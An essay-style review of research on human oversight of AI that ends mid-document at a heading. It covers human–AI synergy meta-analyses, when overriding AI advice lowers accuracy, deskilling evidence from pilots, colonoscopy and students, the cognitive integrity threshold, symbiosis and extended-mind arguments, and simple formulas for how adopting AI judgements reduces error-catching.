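If a person relied on an AI exactly when appropriate, the two would do better together than either could alone, which researchers call synergy. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for synergy in 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, a difference between averages measured in standard deviations.

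People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Three tasks from one series of experiments used the same interface and the same pool of participants, and two of them show the contrast well:

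| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who is good at a task is also better at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. But this is a hypothesis, and people may also be able to correct more errors when the AI is weaker because it makes more of them.

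The average also combines results from different kinds of tasks. Human–AI combinations lost accuracy when people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27) but showed a gain, which could be due to chance, when people created something such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall effect, which left open whether newer systems would do better.

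The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The loss persists, but the uncertainty ranges for the 2024 and 2026 results overlap, so there is little reason to think it has grown.

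Most of the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* did not test the AI alone, so only 54 of the 451 allow a comparison between a person working with an AI and whichever of the two did better alone. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments probably used models well behind current ones. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That supports dividing the work rather than having a person recheck all of it, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

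A more optimistic reading is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI errs. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants saw explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they got both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), but too uncertain to rule out no gain.

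None of the studies directly compared people with and without feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Their explanation fits the theory well, since feedback could raise people's sensitivity by teaching them which outputs to doubt. Many real overseers get feedback late or never. For example, a recruiter who rejects an applicant on an AI's advice will probably not find out how well the applicant would have done.

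### When overriding lowers accuracy

Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions, they will disagree about 230 times. The AI will be right in about 190 of those cases and the person in about 40. If the person overrode the AI every time they disagreed, about five in six overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

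A careful person overrides only when an answer looks clearly wrong, but even that may not be enough. An override policy improves accuracy on such questions only if

p × H > (1 − p) × F

where *p* is the AI's error rate. The overseer who flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones would help a weaker AI and harm a stronger one:

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected in 1,000 | Right answers spoiled | Change in correct answers |
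|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | −17.5 |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | −43.5 |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row, but stops being useful once the AI errs less than about once in 13 answers. An ideal overseer would adapt by objecting less often. If the AI errs 5% of the time, the most accurate policy for an overseer with the same sensitivity is to flag only about 27% of wrong answers and 0.6% of right ones. That would add about eight correct answers per 1,000, but it would let nearly three quarters of the errors through.

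The case for keeping a human overseer is stronger when some errors do more harm than others. If an uncaught error is ten times as bad as a spoiled right answer, the overseer in the 5% row cuts total harm by about half, from 500 units to 248, even though accuracy falls. The experiments in the meta-analyses mostly measured average performance, so they provide little evidence on whether people catch the rare error that would do enormous damage.

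The harm from a mistaken objection also depends on what happens next. If a doctor's doubt about an AI's diagnosis leads to another test, then doubting the 48 good answers in the example takes some time and money, but nobody has to replace those answers with wrong ones. Checking is then worthwhile under the cost-of-checking rule whenever the harm from the errors it prevents outweighs the time and money spent on the extra tests.

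A person who is worse than the AI at a task overall may still know something it doesn't. For example, a benefits clerk may calculate payments less accurately than the software but know that an applicant moved house last week. *AutoAnalysis* and its predecessor compare overall performance, which can hide this kind of knowledge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends establishing who is more competent at each task, who has information the other lacks, and when a person's review is necessary, before putting anyone in the loop. The clerk might then leave the arithmetic to the software and check only whether its facts about the applicant are still true.

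## Losing the skill and understanding that checking needs

An overseer needs some knowledge of a task to recognise a wrong answer, and people gain most of that knowledge by doing the task. When a machine takes over the work, people may lose the ability to do it or judge it, which researchers call deskilling. People who start the job after that may never gain the ability.

### Bainbridge's ironies

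The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants. She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Automation takes away the practice operators need to take over from it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots the target one way and then the other. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. But operators mostly take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

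Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge argues that people recall best what they use often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no time for that.

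A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. If so, a plant could seem safe for years and become less safe as its older staff retired, even if nobody changed the machinery.

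People who use the best automation may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. Suppose a radiologist reads 20 scans a day with an AI system that is wrong on one scan in 200. An error will occur about every ten working days. With a better system that is wrong on one scan in 2,000, an error will occur about every 100 working days, or five months. If the radiologist misses some of these errors, the ones they notice will be even further apart.

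A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Endsley has since extended them to AI.

### What airline pilots forget

Pilots offer a good test of Bainbridge's argument because most learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

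The pilots' hand-flying had held up well. During the arrival phase, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots when flying fully by hand, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet only two of the 16 said they practised flying without any of these aids at least sometimes.

Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, pilots had to work out where they were from radio beacons and decide what to do next. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Nearly all of them tuned the beacons correctly, so they still knew how to use the equipment, but they lost track of the flight. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the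 flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five who didn't check drifted from their assigned altitude, as did seven of those who did. So every pilot noticed a problem, but most still followed the faulty instrument for a while.

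This experiment can't show that automation caused these weaknesses, because nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. In an older study that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months. Tests before and after the break showed that their hand-eye skills survived, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position got significantly worse. Unlike those pilots, airline pilots can rehearse the mental work by following what the flight computer does.

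Casner and colleagues asked pilots every two minutes or so whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This may be because pilots who follow the automation closely keep their skills, or because the inattentive pilots were always worse navigators.

If the pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for oversight, which depends much more on keeping track of a situation and diagnosing faults than on manual skill.

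### Doctors who had worked with AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

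Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, so they had learned the skill long before AI arrived.

Lost skill may not explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, and that the extra work might be to blame. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown less than the number of colonoscopies did, but the mix of patients probably changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,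 adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which could have greatly affected how much they found.

The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. A lower rate would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but it would also fit a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

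Budzyń and colleagues argue that the abilities of such experienced doctors were unlikely to have changed within three months for reasons unrelated to the AI, but the short period is equally a reason to doubt deskilling. The researchers suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the doctors were looking less carefully but could still recognise an adenoma, and their performance might recover quickly.

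*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, tested whether any effect lasts. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian and Polish rates in this table are not directly comparable.

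| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got reliably better or worse at working without AI. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

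The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is also imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. It also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show any decline in finding them.

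*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it improved. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the Polish result as a signal, meaning it suggests a hypothesis but does not establish it. That seems right, and the Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss less likely.

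Even if doctors do lose skill, using AI might still be worthwhile. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, which found that AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients before AI is introduced. Afterwards they find them in 36% when the AI is on, but only 24% when it is off, because they have lost some skill. Patients are better off on average as long as the AI is on for more than half of the examinations. If it is on for 90% of them, overall detection rises to 34.8%.

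That calculation leaves out the doctor's role in catching the AI's errors. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas alone will probably also find fewer of those the AI misses. The Polish and Norwegian studies did not measure this, since they counted what doctors found with and without AI, but not how much of it the AI had missed.

### Learning with AI from the start

Unlike the experienced doctors, a beginner who always works with AI may never develop the skill in the first place. Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of this than there is for experts losing their skill.

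*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Students with access did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam they took without it. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have misjudged who was learning more. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), another version of the AI in the trial, designed to guide students through problems, largely avoided this harm.

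The same paper describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those randomly given access to AI showed less mastery of the library afterwards. How they used the AI seemed to affect how much they learned, but the programmers chose how to use it, so those who learned more may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

People who lose access to AI may do worse because they give up sooner, even if they are still able to do the work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people. On the final three problems, which everyone did without AI, people who had used it earlier solved 76% and the others solved 89%. The earlier AI users also skipped more problems. Lost persistence may harm oversight as much as lost skill, since a person who won't work through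 a difficult output is unlikely to find the error in it, but it would need a different remedy.

Choosing to use AI can also be a sign of weaker skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Some of that gap may have existed before anyone used AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites an experiment that found no later loss of skill from AI help, and concludes overall that such results do not establish lasting harm. Most of these experiments tested people soon after they had used AI, not over the decades of a career.

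Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted solution even if one used the AI to learn and the other used it to avoid learning. The records suggest that evaluations that prohibit AI can reveal the difference. The evidence is indirect because Yao inferred who was using AI from patterns in their submissions, but it suggests that an employer can't judge a future overseer's skill from work done with AI.

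AI can also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so personal differences could easily explain the result. A benefit is still plausible, because a box drawn around a polyp shows a trainee what to look for, much as an instructor would. A student who is given a finished answer to a mathematics problem has far less to practise on.

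A small and widely cited study by Kosmyna and colleagues, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, used EEG to record people's brain activity as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the least neural engagement, according to Zhou. This is weak evidence of deskilling, because any tool that saves effort might reduce brain activity during use. Adding up a bill with a calculator, for example, does not in itself make someone worse at addition. To show a loss of skill, researchers would need to compare how well people write later without help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* makes a similar objection to surveys in which people say they think less hard when using AI.

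### How much understanding an overseer needs

Nobody can keep every skill that a machine has taken over, so it would help to know which ones oversight requires. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum that they call the cognitive integrity threshold. It is the least understanding a person needs, in a given role, to do three things:

- *Verify* an output, by looking for contradictions and unsupported steps instead of stopping when it sounds right.
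- *Reconstruct* the reasoning behind it under time pressure, without the AI's help.
- *Know the limits* of the system's work, and stop or call for help when evidence is missing or the case is too uncertain.

For example, a doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis of chest pain might verify it by noticing that a blood test contradicts it. To reconstruct it, the doctor would list the conditions that could cause the pain and work out which the evidence rules out. Knowing the limits might mean realising that nobody can settle the question without a scan.

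Lin and colleagues distinguish this minimum from the ability to do the whole job. A programmer may forget the exact syntax of a language, but must still understand how the parts of a program depend on one another and how they could fail. The minimum also differs from vigilance, because someone may be watching closely when a system fails and still not know what to do.

One proposal is to test staff while they work without AI. A hospital could give doctors patient records with planted errors, and a software company could ask programmers to diagnose a deliberately inserted bug. If staff fail, the organisation should change how they work with the AI, give the oversight to someone else, or stop holding them responsible for errors they cannot catch.

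The proposal is useful because it turns a vague worry into something an employer could test. But it requires more of doctors than Lin and colleagues suggest. They write that doctors would not have to be able to diagnose patients without AI, yet one of their tests requires doctors to list the possible diagnoses unaided, which is a large part of diagnosing. They also hold that strength in one of the three capacities cannot make up for weakness in another, which is doubtful wherever help is available. For example, a nurse who cannot reconstruct how an AI calculated a dose can still catch an error by noticing that the dose looks too high and phoning the pharmacist.

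### Does oversight collapse suddenly?

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily. While the AI works well, it makes up for whatever its users no longer understand, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens and the users cannot cope. Lin and colleagues argue for this claim but do not measure it.

Their argument shows that people may discover the loss suddenly, but it may have happened gradually. If so, regular tests could have measured it before it became obvious.

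If understanding affects only an overseer's ability to recognise errors, there is no reason to expect the catch rate to collapse as understanding declines. An overseer whose chance of recognising an error falls from 60% to 50% catches a sixth fewer errors, and one whose chance falls from 60% to 30% catches half as many as before.

Recovering from a failure may suffer more from lost skill, because it can take many steps. If a diagnosis requires ten steps and a person gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole diagnosis succeeds about 60% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 80% about 11%. The success rate falls steeply as accuracy per step drops, but there is no threshold at which it suddenly collapses.

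Each emergency has a deadline, so a pilot who comes to need six minutes instead of four to work out what is wrong can no longer handle an emergency that allows five. But deadlines vary, so the pilot's overall ability declines gradually. If deadlines are spread evenly between two and ten minutes, the same slowdown reduces the share of emergencies the pilot can handle from 75% to 50%.

A better argument for collapse comes from the cost of checking. Suppose 2% of an AI's invoices are wrong, an uncaught error costs $1,000 and each check costs $10. Checking every invoice pays only if the clerk spots more than half of the errors. A clerk who spots 60% should check every invoice. As the clerk's skill fades, the catch rate falls, but checking still just pays at 51%. At 49% it no longer does, so a sensible clerk stops checking. The catch rate then drops from about half to zero, and the clerk loses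 the practice that checking gave.

Real clerks do not calculate this precisely, and some invoices are more worth checking than others, so the drop would be less abrupt. An employer could also prevent it by requiring checks. But the example shows how a small loss of skill could end oversight altogether, in a way that Lin and colleagues do not discuss.

Researchers could test the claim by training people to different levels of understanding, planting the same errors for all of them and plotting the share of errors caught against the level of understanding. There is little evidence so far. When Casner and colleagues made every airspeed reading wrong, the number of stall warnings that pilots triggered ranged from none to 13. This looks more like a range of ability than a split between pilots who could cope and pilots who couldn't, but it comes from only 16 pilots in one emergency.

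If there is a real threshold, the tests can separate staff who can oversee the AI from staff who can't, even when their scores are close. If the decline is gradual, organisations have to judge how many missed errors are tolerable, and they should set a higher pass mark where errors do more harm.

### Can people judge work they no longer do?

People usually answer worries about deskilling by pointing to calculators. Most people stopped doing long division by hand, with little apparent harm. On this view, AI is another tool that lets people forget a tedious skill and learn something more valuable.

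Calculators are easy to oversee, though. They almost never make mistakes, so most wrong answers come from pressing the wrong key. Anyone who can see that 48 × 21 is about 1,000 will notice that 10,080 is wrong. Checking requires rough estimation, which people can keep without ever doing long division. People can therefore safely lose a skill if they don't need it to spot the errors that occur.

People can check some AI output that they could not have produced, just as someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can confirm that a completed one is right by looking along the rows, columns and boxes. Bainbridge's "impossible task" is too pessimistic a description of work like this, because the checker does not need to follow how the machine reached its answer. Comparing a figure with its source is also fairly easy, which is probably why the online workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught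 most wrong digits but missed most figures that broke one of the task's rules.

Omissions are even harder to catch. A contract may be well written but lack a clause that lets the client end it. Nothing on the page is wrong, so readers will notice the gap only if they have some idea of what such a contract should contain. Lawyers usually learn this by drafting contracts and seeing what goes wrong with them.

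People may also be able to learn to check work without having done it themselves. Film critics who have never directed can judge a film, and an experienced editor may spot a weak argument in a field they have never worked in. Both have had a lot of practice at judging. This is consistent with Bainbridge's claim that knowledge develops through use and feedback, provided that the person really evaluates the work and later finds out whether the evaluation was right.

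Many people who work with AI may also be getting less of this practice. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers compared their work with and without AI. Their answers suggest that when they work with AI, they review other people's code less and receive less feedback on code. This suggests that reading code is becoming less common too, even though programmers often hear that it will matter more than writing code. The answers are self-reported and don't measure how well programmers do this work.

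Other programmers say AI has taught them new skills. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI newly lets them do. About 37% described taking on work they couldn't do before, and developers reported learning as they went. These reports suggest that AI can build ability as well as erode it.

AI also puts more people in charge of work they have never done. Choudhuri finds that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to judge it. A developer who builds a first mobile app with AI can easily see whether it opens and the buttons work. It is much harder to see whether the app stores passwords safely, and a developer who has never had to protect a password may not think to check.

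## When the AI helps form the judgement that is supposed to check it

A developer who doesn't know how an app should store passwords can ask an AI, often the same one that wrote the app. The answer may well be good, but an AI that stores passwords unsafely may also describe its method as safe. The developer will then feel more confident in the app, although everything they know about its safety came from the AI.

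Some researchers nevertheless think that working this closely with AI is the best way to keep people in charge of it. This idea predates most of the research on supervising automation.

### The case for symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) took the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree needs a particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, so neither can do without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would become partners of this kind and together think in ways no human brain ever had.

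In 1957, J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of how he spent the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He would plot graphs and convert other people's measurements into a comparable form for hours, and then see the answer within seconds. He noticed that he often chose what to work on according to how much clerical labour it would take. He was his own only subject, so the figure is anecdotal, but it helps explain why he wanted a computer to take over the preparatory work.

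In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the computer's output. They also deal with rare situations nobody has programmed for. The computer searches, calculates, tests hypotheses against data and displays the results. It may help with diagnosis and with recognising what is relevant, but only in "a clearly secondary status".

Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had meant to automate completely, where people did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines". The operators in Bainbridge's industrial plants worked in systems like these.

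Someone who works with an AI as a partner should be less prone than someone who only monitors it to the passive thinking that Endsley and Kiris blamed for lost awareness. A person who drafts a report with an AI has to read its suggestions to use them, and knows what the report is for. Working this closely should therefore make people more likely to look at the AI's output. It also involves the person more than an intermediate level of automation does, because they help to frame the problem as well as choose an answer.

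Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, contrasts Licklider's computer, which resembles a colleague, with the tools that the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962 for extending a person's abilities. Shneiderman belongs to Engelbart's tradition and wants AI to be a "supertool" under human control. Tong prefers symbiosis and argues that an AI that explains itself lets the two partners adapt to each other, until the person understands the system's limits and both work from a shared understanding of what each does well. Tong concludes that lasting gains come when the AI becomes part of how the person thinks. The evidence doesn't establish this. Human–AI teams seem to do better at creating content than at making decisions, but this doesn't show that the successful teams had internalised the AI.

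Gutoreva and colleagues make the most direct claim about safety, that nobody can make AI safe by constraining it from outside. They argue that supervision depends on a person whose thinking is separate from the system. An AI that shapes what people notice and how they frame a choice also shapes the thinking they would use to supervise it. The researchers think good design cannot restore that separation, so alignment has to come from "co-regulation", in which the person and the AI constrain each other.

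A doctor and an AI might work this way when choosing a treatment. The doctor decides which risks the patient would accept, and the AI points out that two of the drugs interact. The doctor asks for the evidence, finds that it comes from much older patients, and rejects the warning or asks for better evidence. Gutoreva and colleagues accept that working closely with AI can lead to deskilling and automation bias. They blame unstructured delegation, in which people hand over judgement without deciding which parts to keep.

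### Degrees of coupling

Gutoreva and colleagues distinguish between AI as a tool, as a social agent and as part of the self. A finer division is more useful for oversight, because what a person can check the AI against depends on how the two are coupled.

| Degree of coupling | Example | What the AI contributes | What the person can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A spreadsheet adds up a budget | A result the person asked for | A rough estimate |
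| Advisor | A chat assistant gives an opinion on a contract | A conclusion | Their own reading of the contract, if they have read it |
| Co-writer | A writing assistant suggests the next sentence of a job reference | Words and arguments, while the person is still deciding what to say | The view they held before they started |
| Personalised assistant | An assistant sorts a manager's messages and recalls past decisions | A selection of what to think about | Information that reaches them some other way |
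| Brain–computer interface | A future implant steers a person's attention | Possibly what the person notices at all | Perhaps very little |

An AI can be physically close to a person without much influencing their judgement. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor is just a tool, because the person can see whether the cursor went where they wanted. A news app on a phone may do far more to shape what its user believes. Gutoreva and colleagues mention interfaces that detect brain activity, alter it and feed the result back in real time. People use these to train attention and self-control, so we learn little from them about whether a person could catch an AI's errors.

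The same product can also move between rows. A manager might ask an assistant to add up some expenses, then ask whether a claim looks suspicious, and then accept its draft of an email accusing an employee of fraud. By the third step the manager may no longer have a separate opinion to compare with the draft.

### Automatic endorsement

The philosophical argument that a device can be part of someone's mind comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The paper imagines Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. Otto wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to see it too, but she remembers the address and walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street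 even before he opened it.

They list four features that make this a clear case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers regard the first three as crucial and the fourth as open to argument.

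The third condition, automatic endorsement, makes oversight difficult because it means accepting information without checking it. Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, who wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and nothing in the notebook or his memory warns him. If an AI fully met the third condition, its user would accept its errors in the same way. A user who examined each of the AI's answers before believing it would be a better overseer, but the AI would then not be part of that user's mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense.

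Otto's trust in his notebook is reasonable because he judged each entry when he wrote it. A chat assistant's user has never seen its answer before, so endorsing it automatically means accepting it unchecked. Clark and Chalmers were least sure about the fourth condition, past endorsement, but it makes the third, automatic endorsement, fairly safe.

People often don't check their own memories either, but they still correct them when they conflict with something else. Twin Otto, whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street, will discover the mistake when he goes there and finds no museum. This works well when outside evidence soon reveals a mistake, but a recruiter who rejects a good applicant because an AI misread their CV may never learn of the error.

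In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would usually fail their test for whether an outside source counts as part of a person's beliefs, except for someone unusually dependent on computers, skilled with them and trusting. They wrote that a source counts less clearly if the person sometimes answers a relevant question with "I don't know" instead of consulting it. Recent experiments have measured how often people still answer "I don't know" when an AI is available.

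Gutoreva and colleagues can avoid the contradiction of treating the AI as both part of a person's mind and open to that person's checks, because they define symbiosis by mutual constraint and distinguish it from the extended mind. But their definition requires the person to actually constrain the AI, and close coupling makes it doubtful that the person does.

### System 0

An AI can influence a judgement before the person starts to think. Psychologists often distinguish System 1, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) adds "System 0", an artificial layer that acts as a "preprocessor" and shapes the information the other two receive. *System 0* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) presents this layer as an extension of the mind that comes before intuition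 and deliberation.

In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) give the example of the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. The AI decides which websites matter and what to take from them, and the reader starts thinking from its summary. They call this the automation of relevance judgement. Licklider gave computers only a secondary part in recognising relevance, so his division of labour no longer describes the way many people use AI.

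Newspapers also select what their readers see. Ganapini and colleagues reply that a newspaper gives all its readers the same selection and that its role is easy to see, while an AI adapts to each person. That is a real difference, though personalised search results and social media feeds already differed from newspapers in this way to a lesser degree.

Filtering matters for oversight because it happens before the person starts looking for errors. Suppose an AI summarises forty witness statements for a lawyer and leaves out the one that contradicts the rest. The lawyer may study the summary carefully and find nothing wrong, because every sentence in it is true. Level 3 of the ten levels of automation has a similar weakness, since the computer narrows the options, but the person at least knows this.

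System 0 is still a theoretical proposal, and Gutoreva and colleagues, who rely on it, acknowledge that it hasn't been tested directly. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, the researcher Jara-Ettinger asks whether people who don't use ChatGPT are really so different from those who do. He adds that people have worried about critical thinking with every advance, and "it hasn't quite happened". This is a fair objection to the claim that AI is changing the human mind. The lawyer's problem remains, though, because a filter can hide an error from someone who thinks just as well as before.

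### What lost independence costs

A simple formula shows what happens to error-catching when people adopt an AI's judgement as their own. Let *h* be the share of cases that a person gets wrong when working alone, and *a* the probability that the person adopts the AI's answer when it is wrong. The person can miss an AI error by adopting it, or by judging independently and making a mistake:

share of AI errors missed = a + (1 − a)h

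The table shows how many of 100 AI errors each of two people would miss. Working alone, one person errs in 20% of cases and the other in 5%.

| Probability of adopting a wrong answer (a) | Missed by the person with h = 0.2 | Missed by the person with h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 33.5 |
| 0.7 | 76 | 71.5 |
| 0.9 | 92 | 90.5 |

If two people judge independently of the AI, the more skilled one misses a quarter as many of its errors as the other. If both adopt 70% of the AI's wrong answers, the difference between them shrinks to 4.5 missed errors in 100. Hiring better experts therefore helps little if they don't use their own judgement.

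The formula assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI tends to make mistakes that people also find tempting, *h* will be higher in the cases where the AI is wrong. On the other hand, the formula counts it as a miss when someone reaches a different wrong answer from the AI's, even though that person may notice the disagreement and look again.

Filtering adds to the number of missed errors. Suppose that 30 of the 100 errors can be recognised only from material the AI left out. Even a person who never adopts the AI's answers will miss those 30 and, with *h* at 0.2, another 14 of the remaining 70.

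A second reviewer may help less than expected. Two independent people who each miss 20% of errors will both miss only 4 in 100. If each instead adopts the AI's wrong answer 70% of the time and misses 20% of the remaining errors, they will both miss about 58 in 100, or about 71 if the AI misleads them on the same 70. Ganapini and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which people who used generative AI to write stories produced work that was more polished but also more alike. This suggests that one AI can influence many people in the same way, although similar stories are not the same as shared mistakes.

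The case for symbiosis depends on whether closer engagement makes up for the lost independence. Suppose a passive monitor looks at 20% of an AI's outputs and judges them independently, while a partner looks at 95% but adopts wrong answers with probability *a* = 0.7. For both, *h* is 0.2, and both act on 90% of the errors they recognise. The monitor's catch rate is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 14%. The partner's is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 21%. The partner catches more errors despite adopting most of the wrong answers, and would catch fewer only if *a* rose above about 0.79. Experiments are needed to find out whether real partners are above or below such a threshold.

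### Experiments on cognitive surrender

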